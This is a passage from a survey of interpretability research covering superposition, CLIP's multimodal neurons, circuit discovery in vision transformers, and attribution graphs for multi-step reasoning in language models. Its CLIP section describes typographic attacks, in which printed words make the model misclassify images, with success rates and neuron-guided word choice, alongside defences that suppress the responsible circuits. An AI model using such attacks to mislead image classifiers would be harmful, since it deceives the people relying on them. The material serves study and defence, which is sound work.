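These critics are as concerned with language models as with InceptionV1, and Cammarata extends the argument to them with a preliminary audit. But superposition could well be wrong for one kind of network and right for the other. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a similar position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. That would fit the mathematics of the toy model, whose compressed vector closely resembles a residual stream. It would also mean that finding no superposition in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream, would be little evidence about whether residual streams have it.

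Some support for reading neurons directly comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron in a language model contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it helps the model produce the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

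The John neuron resembles the V-shape reading of 4e:55, since both neurons looked polysemantic until someone described them differently. But Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a person who can read each neuron may still need to know how dozens of them work together. Larger models also require more reading. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes Goodfire's more technical case that neurons in language models are concise and predictable enough to study directly.

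### What skilled readers were led to see

If the researchers misread these circuits, they did so despite being among the people most experienced at interpreting neural networks. Experience doesn't correct an error in the image itself. If the optimization drifts towards dogs, even a careful observer will see dogs, and generating more images with the same method will produce more dogs.

The mistake then affects how researchers interpret the weights, because they judge whether a connection is strange by the names they have given the neurons at each end. A strong weight from a car neuron to a "dog neuron" seems to need a special explanation, but it wouldn't if the second neuron were labeled as detecting objects seen head-on. The weights of InceptionV1 have not changed since 2020, so the dispute is entirely about what to call the neurons they connect.

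The superposition explanation also discouraged people from checking whether cats and cars have anything in common. If a network packs features together only because they don't interfere, there is no point in looking for a connection, and it makes more sense to build a tool that separates them. Many researchers did so with sparse autoencoders. In a 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important problem in the field. The toy models gave researchers good reason to think superposition could happen, but the published evidence that InceptionV1 had mixed a clean feature into neurons that also respond to other things was a single circuit.

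The same pressures could now work in the other direction. Someone who expects neurons to be coherent will look for a shared property until they find one, and the 2017 finding that random combinations of neurons often look interpretable shows how easy that is. Money may add to the pressure. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This is a good reason to want people with less at stake to reproduce the V shape, though it isn't evidence against it.

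Someone else could test the two readings by repeating, for 4e:55, the blind labelling Cammarata used in his work on curves. They would label each photograph once for whether it shows a cat or a car and once for whether it contains a V. Photographs where the labels disagree would help distinguish the readings. For example, a round-faced cat looking straight at the camera should excite the neuron strongly on the 2020 reading and weakly on the new one.

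## Written labels that fool an image model: circuits in CLIP and vision transformers

Cammarata could defend his reading of neuron 4e:55 by pointing to a shape that cats and cars share. But some neurons in CLIP, an image model that OpenAI announced in early 2021, respond to things that are clearly related but share no shape. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the printed word "spider".

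CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector. Training on captioned pictures from the internet moved each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the text whose vector best matches the photograph's.

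### Neurons that respond to a name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied convolutional versions of CLIP with the methods they had used on InceptionV1. They took the word "multimodal" from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers had described a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. InceptionV1 has a neuron for people's faces that hardly responds to drawn faces or text.

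The group checked 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, but each of their meanings made sense. The group couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

The meanings of some polysemantic neurons seemed suspiciously linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look alike only when written down. Such links prompted the idea that Cammarata later called recursive generalization, though Goh and colleagues had not ruled out coincidence.

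The researchers couldn't explain everything CLIP recognises with single neurons. CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. The information didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter post about the work, suggests that a direction across many neurons, or something more complicated, may encode it.

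### Writing "iPod" on an apple

If a written word activates the same neuron as the thing it names, writing on an object might change how CLIP classifies the object. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested trying this. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They called this a typographic attack.

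Printing a word on a photograph can change how CLIP classifies it. In tests of this attack, the word appeared at the same eight positions on each photograph, and the attack succeeded if the word's category became CLIP's first choice. On a photograph of a chihuahua, "pizza" raised the probability of pizza to 83.7% and cut that of chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5%. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, "trash" produced the category "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. The best attacks succeeded on 97% of photographs while changing about 7% of the pixels.

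The researchers chose some of these words by studying what individual neurons respond to. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, so they printed dollar signs on photographs, which changed the model's label to "piggy bank" for 36.4% of them. Knowing what the neuron responds to let them correctly predict a change in the whole model's output. They found other words by trying short category names and keeping those that worked, so the success rates describe strong attacks rather than typical words.

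Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, objected in the Alignment Newsletter to describing the result as CLIP mistaking an apple for an iPod. The picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and the test allows only one category as an answer. He later reported that better-worded category texts greatly reduce the problem, which suggests that CLIP's vector still represents the apple. In an experiment described in the same newsletter, Stanislav Fort added handwritten labels naming the correct category to a set of small photographs, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. CLIP's ability to read is therefore useful, but an attacker can exploit it, and the practical question is whether someone can switch it off without damaging the rest of the model.

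### Why transformers are harder to trace

To stop a model from reading text in images, researchers need to know how information about the word gets from the pixels to the output. Most later work on this uses vision transformer versions of CLIP, which are harder to trace than InceptionV1.

A vision transformer has a token for each patch of the image, often hundreds in total, plus a class token that collects information about the whole image. In a convolutional network, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector are the same for every photograph, whereas the patches a transformer's attention head reads from depend on the image. A head may connect the top left patch to the centre in one photograph but not in the next.

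Another difficulty is that the residual stream lets each component receive information from every earlier one, so the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of layers.

Experiments on images are also harder to set up. With a language model, a researcher can replace "Louvre" with "Colosseum" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. A zebra in an image covers many patches and has no equally simple replacement. CLIP, unlike an ImageNet classifier, has no fixed list of answers, so a researcher has to choose a task before asking which parts of the model carry it out.

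### Searching for the connections that matter

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) address these problems with Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). It adapts a search procedure used on language models to look for important connections, called edges, between components. They tested it on ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

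The components are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the final scores. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. To keep the search manageable, all the heads in a layer share one receiving point. ViT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this scheme gives about 2,000 edges.

For each photograph of a zebra, the researchers use a second version in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. They run the model on both and save what every component adds to the residual stream. They can then cut an edge by giving the receiver the sender's output from the zebra-free run. The input to a component v becomes

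input(v) = Σᵤ [ i(u→v) · r(u, clean) + (1 − i(u→v)) · r(u, corrupted) ]

where r is what sender u contributes, and i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it has been cut.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three heads contribute 4, 2 and 1 to an MLP block when the zebra is there, and 0, 2 and 1 when it is gone. The block's full input with the zebra is 7. Cutting the first edge lowers it to 3. Cutting the second changes nothing, because that head contributes 2 with or without the zebra. Edges that carry only the background therefore drop out of the circuit.

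The search then works as follows:

1. Start with every edge intact and a batch of 128 photographs of one class, all of which the model classifies correctly.
2. Cut one edge and measure how much the score for the correct class changes.
3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge cut. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Move on to the next edge, keeping all earlier cuts in place.

Żukowska and colleagues judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness and sparsity. Faithfulness is how accurately the model classifies the photographs when only the circuit's edges carry information from the clean image. Sparsity is the fraction of edges that remain. They use the class score instead of accuracy for the search, so that the search does not optimize the measure used in the final test.

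On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best rival method estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of cutting the edge, and its circuits needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it has to test every edge at least once.

These figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. The accuracy test for a zebra circuit contains only zebras, so a circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would get a perfect score. In one experiment that partly addresses this problem, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes without further training, and the merged circuit could tell the two classes apart.

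The circuits' contents also look sensible. Those for two breeds of corgi share far more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which most resembles those for rifles. But a tenth of 2,000 edges is still 200, and the method doesn't show what any of them represent. It finds where information about zebras flows, but a person would still have to work out whether a given edge carries information about stripes, legs or the outline of a horse.

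### Switching off the route for text

For typographic attacks, the researchers reversed the roles of the two images. They used the photograph with a word on it as the clean input and the same photograph without the word as the corrupted one, so the search kept the edges that carry the word's effect. They first tried 29 words, which varied widely in effect. The word "orange", printed large, changed the answer to orange for 56.5% of photographs, while "projectile" never worked. They built circuits for 13 of the effective words.

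To switch a circuit off, they did not simply delete its edges. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference v between its output with the word and without it. On a new image, they measured how much of v the component's output h contained and subtracted it:

h′ = h − α · ReLU(c) · v

Here c is the amount of v in h, and α sets the strength. ReLU ensures that nothing happens when the output points away from v. The averages for three ways of placing the text were:

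| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy on images with the word | Accuracy on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The drop in attack success is partly built in, because the researchers chose the strength that reduced it by 90%. The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative. It was less than 1.5 percentage points for words on the picture itself, but about 7 for words around the border. Accuracy on the attacked photographs improved but didn't return to normal, so the text still interferes with recognition even when it no longer determines the answer.

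As a control, the researchers intervened on the same number of edges outside the circuit. Attacks became less successful only after the model's general performance had badly deteriorated, and in some settings they became more successful. These results support the claim that the search found a particular route. Intervening only in early layers was enough to block most attacks.

The control was less clear-cut in a second application, in which the researchers used circuits for weapons to stop CLIP from matching harmless pictures with captions that had words about danger added. The rate of such matches fell from 11.68% to around 5%, but using random edges instead also reduced it to around 9%, so a large part of the drop came simply from disturbing the model.

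Other researchers trace the same ability to whole attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that attention layers add information about written words to the class token, while MLP layers remove or obscure it. Its circuit is a set of heads, and its defence removes only their contribution to the class token. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) broke each head's output into sparse features to check what such heads represent as well as where they attend. They scored each feature in two ways. The first score measures how similar the images that activate the feature are, since text features tend to respond to images that have only their lettering in common. For the second, they added text at a known place in an image and measured whether more attention to that text would strengthen the feature.

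The first score is weakened by its use of CLIP to measure how similar images are, because typographic attacks work by using lettering to distort how CLIP represents an image. The second score doesn't have this problem, and the intervention tests both. When Liu and colleagues shifted the attention of the selected heads away from the image patches and onto the class token, accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 1%. They made this drop smaller by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large, a sign that the image contained text.

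### What the connections carry

Vi-CD identifies connections but not what passes along them. The strength of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the work that found curve detectors in a vision transformer, is in showing what passes between layers. It replaces the residual stream at each layer with sparse autoencoder features and traces how features in one layer affect those in the next. Researchers had already built similar replacement models for language models. People labelled 6,600 features by hand, about 200 per layer in each of three models, including CLIP.

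The importance of a link from feature u to a later feature d is approximately

I(u→d) = (effect of d on the output) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the typical activation of u. The two effects are gradients, which ordinary methods calculate poorly in vision transformers, so the researchers corrected them. They start with the features that matter most for the chosen class in the last layer, then pick the features in the layer before that most influence these, and continue back to the beginning. They also average each feature over all the patches. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster and the diagrams small enough to read, but it discards where in the image a feature was active.

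In one example, a photograph of a Granny Smith apple activates features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it dominates the final decision.

The labels also revealed position features, which convolutional networks have less need for. A transformer receives an explicit signal for the position of each patch. Many early features respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what it contains, and together they cover the whole image. Later features combine them into broader regions. One feature in layer 3 responds to the left side of an object, and its circuit includes some of these position features. The explanation of this feature is incomplete because the circuit also includes an error term, the part of the residual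 stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

Dividing the image into patches affects how a vision transformer detects some shapes. A first-layer detector for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner fits inside one patch. The curve circuit, by contrast, starts from colour contrasts and works in much the same way as the one in InceptionV1.

The researchers define faithfulness as the share of the class score that a circuit recovers, where 0% means no better than an empty circuit and 100% means as good as the whole model. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, feature circuits scored 94.1% for ViT and 82.3% for CLIP, while circuits of single neurons scored 61.4% and 32.4%. The method implies that these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which nobody had good reason to expect to be meaningful. If so, the comparison would be weak evidence against reading networks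 neuron by neuron, and would show little about neurons inside the MLP blocks.

The links between features did less well in a separate test. The researchers removed features from one layer and measured how much the later features in the circuit weakened. The average score for ViT was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. A circuit can therefore reproduce the output well even if many of the links between its features are weak.

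Still, one of these diagrams led to a useful repair. The circuit for freight cars included features for wheels and containers, but also for graffiti, because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti. The researchers used one photograph per class to find such misleading features in seven classes, then removed them. The model's score for telling the real object from the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

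### When different photographs give a different circuit

A circuit that describes how a model recognizes zebras shouldn't depend much on which zebra images the researcher used. Żukowska and colleagues ran their search 20 times per class with different samples. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges, and about a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. Edges from attention heads were the least stable, and larger samples gave more consistent results. The researchers suggest that the model has several overlapping routes, any of which can produce the same answer. Chance differences in the search could also explain the pattern, because removing an edge changes the model in which the next one is tested.

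*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep only the stable parts of a circuit, and it works with any search procedure. The method deletes each image from the sample with a probability of 60%, runs the search on the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes only the components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. The method rejects components that are absent from more than 95% and abstains on the rest, leaving them out too.

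This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone changes r images in the original sample, and p is the probability of deleting an image. With probability pʳ, all the changed images are among those deleted, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If its share was above τ, it keeps a majority as long as

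τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The settings used for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which make the right-hand side 0.55. One change satisfies the condition because 0.6 is larger than 0.55, but two changes do not because 0.6² is 0.36. The guarantee therefore covers adding, removing or replacing only one photograph. Covering five changes would require deleting about 89% of the sample each time, which would leave few photographs for the search unless the sample is large.

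The image circuits in this study consist of channels, as in the early work on InceptionV1; the researchers certified edges only in GPT-2, a language model. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, their circuits reached 95% accuracy on ImageNet with 34% of the channels. Without the voting, accuracy was 83% with 70% of the channels. On a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the certified circuits reached 94%.

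The complete network gets only 7% of those difficult photographs right, so a circuit that gets many of the others right is not reproducing what the network does. As with Vi-CD, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, and removing the channels that support other classes makes the right answer easier to reach. The residual replacement study treats scores above 100% as no better than 100% because it aims to match the model, not beat it.

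The features that the voting removes raise a similar problem. For digital watches, the stable channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the discarded ones respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call the hand and wrist channels spurious. Hands and wrists may be a poor guide to what a watch is, but the network may well use them, just as ViT used graffiti to recognize freight cars. Someone looking for unreliable cues that a network uses would want those channels in the circuit.

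### How a flame leads to "angry"

Unlike a zebra or a watch, anger has no typical appearance, yet CLIP can match an icon of a red face with flames to the word "angry". *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it does so through concrete things that people associate with the idea. Linguists call it metonymy when one thing stands for another associated with it, as a crown does for a king.

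Researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and used a language model to list what each icon shows. They trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of CLIP. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input through a few active features, rather than reproduce its own input. For each icon, they traced the contributions to the correct word back through these features. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and the share of objects, such as faces and flames, grew with depth.

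Three people judged 300 of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an abstract word. Where a majority agreed, they classed 45.6% as metonymic and found some specific connection in 74.6%. The share with a specific connection was 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong words. The links barely correlated (about 0.07) with how often the two words occur together in CLIP's training captions, so the captions alone do not explain them.

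CLIP used a different path for icons that contained little except the written word. In a typical example, "bang", the path ran from dark strokes through a feature for fonts to the answer, without passing through a feature for any object. This path was much weaker in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions, as one would expect if CLIP learned to read because reading helped it match pictures with text.

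The researchers tested whether the paths matter by adding random noise to the features along them. Noise in the paths that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct word to roughly a seventh, while the same noise in randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Restoring the answer required both the circuit and 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside it.

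The labels on these paths are simpler than the features they describe. The method discards every label that doesn't fit the image, so a feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled only "red" when the icon contains no circle. This makes a single path easier to follow but hides other meanings the feature may have. Icons are also the easiest case, because designers draw them so that a flame or a heart suggests the right idea at a glance.

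## From a city to its state capital: tracing a chain of reasoning in a language model

To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might go through the same two steps internally, without writing "Texas", or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to trace the model's computation to find out which happens.

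*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using features learned by a second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons. If the neurons work as well as the learned features, researchers may not need the second network. Cammarata and his critics disagree partly about whether they need it.

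### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes Anthropic's method. It starts with transcoders, the tool researchers used to trace CLIP's path from a flame to "angry". Because a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, researchers can calculate how one feature affects another without going through the neurons in between.

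Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If aᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of MLP layer n is

ŷⁿ = W(1→n)a¹ + W(2→n)a² + … + W(n→n)aⁿ

where each W is a learned table of weights. This design makes the diagrams shorter. On a prompt that asked for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer.

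Substituting the predictions for all the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model that copies the original poorly. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence. For Haiku, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features. About 235 features were active on an average token, and the average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

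To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error node at each layer and token to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values on that prompt. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

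### Edges that add up

With these quantities fixed, the total input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The researchers draw the computation as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) adds up every direct path between the two, including paths through attention heads that carry information from one token to another. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input. If that total is above a learned threshold, it becomes the feature's activation, and otherwise the activation is zero.

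Here is an example with three nodes and invented numbers. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 1.5 = 6. If Texas has no other input and 6 is above its threshold, its activation is also 6. Texas has a weight of 1 to the output "Austin", and Dallas has a direct weight of 0.5. The score for "Austin" is then

6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 8

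The two-step route supplies 6 of this and the shortcut supplies 2.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers measure how much each one influences the output along paths of any length. They ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total going into its target, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. If N is the resulting table, the influence along all paths is

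B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Texas provides 6/8 = 0.75 of the input to "Austin", and Dallas provides 0.25 directly. All of Texas's own input comes from Dallas, so the total influence of Dallas is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1. Judged by its direct edge alone, Dallas would have seemed only a third as important as Texas.

The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. A researcher then reads text examples for each feature, names it, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

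The right way to group features depends on the prompt. One feature that Lindsey and colleagues placed in the Texas group responds to law and government in Texas. Its connection to law has little to do with its role in this prompt but might matter a great deal in another.

The finished diagram for Haiku has two main routes, one from Dallas to Texas and the other from the word "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Both lead to a group of features that promotes "Austin". Direct positive connections also run from Dallas to Austin, so the graph contains both the chain of reasoning and the shortcut.

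### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They had named and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

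They then tried to change the state without changing the city. They traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California. Some other swaps, all to places that were not US states, required activating the new features more strongly.

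The swap shows that Haiku can use the state to choose the capital, but not how much its normal answer depends on doing so. The researchers suppressed a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, and they often activated added features well above their usual level. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they needed such strong interventions because their features capture each mechanism only partly. In the invented example, setting Texas to zero leaves "Austin" with a score of 2, while setting it to −6 gives −4. The stronger intervention is more likely to change the answer, but it also moves the model further from how it normally operates.

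Some of the apparent confirmations were also guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

To check the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed the features in 20 of them one at a time. The graphs' predicted influence between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the original model and its local replacement. The results were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

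### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Holding attention fixed causes some of the failures. In one test, Haiku had to choose from three years for the end of the Second World War. The graph traced its answer, "B", mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that depended on where the attention heads took their information from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

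Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal later on but couldn't trace what had activated them.

A graph also shows only active features. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another, and the suppressed feature won't appear unless the researcher already suspects that it matters.

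Even the active features may be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say Austin" may therefore describe a set of more specialised features, each active in only some of the contexts where the model says "Austin".

### The same question, neuron by neuron

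Arora and colleagues argue that neurons had looked like a poor basis for circuits partly because earlier comparisons measured them in the wrong place. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then takes weighted sums of them to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had often used that vector's coordinates, which need not mean anything individually. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, after the nonlinear function has acted on each neuron separately. In their tests, this made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

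They also changed the method for scoring neurons. The usual one, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten gradient calculations in their set-up, while their alternative, RelP, takes one. RelP calculates the gradient through a simplified model in which attention patterns, rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron stay fixed. The score of a neuron v is

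score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v

where x is the prompt, x′ is an altered version of it and m is the output to explain. If there is no altered version, v(x′) is zero.

RelP makes a further adjustment for Llama's neurons because each activation is the product of two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients at such products, so each number gets 3 and the total matches the activation.

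The first test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. Harder sentences put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type of sentence, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of prompts. On 40 new pairs, they kept the top neurons and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived, on a scale from 0 (the preference with every neuron at its average) to 1 (the full model's preference). About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Sparse autoencoder features for the MLP layers did no better. Setting only the top 200 neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the preference.

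These neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention layers still have to carry information from the subject to the place where the verb will go. The circuit also becomes much larger when it includes connections (edges). Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

They wrote 50 questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest answers. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. They picked 23 of these whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

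Arora and colleagues call it striking that the groups match Anthropic's even though the model and units are different. But they already knew Anthropic's categories when they picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, so the selection probably accounts for some of the match. A few of the labels also don't fit their neurons well. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un".

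Steering provides better evidence because it doesn't depend on the descriptions being right. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, which suggests they help link the city to its state. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state".

To study the step from state to capital, Arora and colleagues varied one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal activation on all 50 questions. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This result is more general than a successful intervention on one sentence.

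### How the two methods compare

| | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed before tracing | An estimated 210 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion | None |
| Faithfulness | Approximate, with error nodes to fill the gaps | No reconstruction error, though the scores rely on a simplified model |
| Size of circuit | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning | 257 neurons for the Dallas question |
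| Human work | Naming features and grouping them into supernodes | Choosing 23 neurons and sorting them into groups |

Neurons need no extra training, so a researcher can use them on any open model straight away, including versions saved at different stages of training, whereas a transcoder may need retraining for each version. Interpreting the neurons still took work, though, since Arora and colleagues relied on descriptions that an earlier project had generated with language models.

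It is harder to say which method is more faithful. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on the same model and sentences, but not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons and found that the neurons did substantially worse, but they counted only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the most informative comparison, which would apply the same gradient-based tracing to all the neurons. Settling the question would require running both methods on the same model and prompts.

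The result partly supports Cammarata's side of the dispute over single neurons, because it shows that researchers can find small sets of neurons that control a language model's answer without first translating them into other features. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, or that a neuron's different meanings are related. The neuron for words ending in "un" may help produce "Austin" because of how the word sounds, and it presumably helps produce many unrelated words too.

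Both methods still need a person to interpret what they find, and that person can easily be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check their interpretations by plotting how each feature responded to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when working only from text examples. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected that the model was adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature that responds to a kind of refusal this way, because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

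A reasonably complete circuit also contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. They have since worked on grouping and describing the neurons automatically.

### A known mechanism seen through a graph

Researchers can check a tracing method against a mechanism they have already worked out by other means. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The next two digits should be greater than 11. They found neurons that together suppress years before the start year and promote years after it.

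Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied attribution graphs to the same task. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for the sentence about 1711. They then calculated how each of the most influential features affected every possible end year, for every possible start year.

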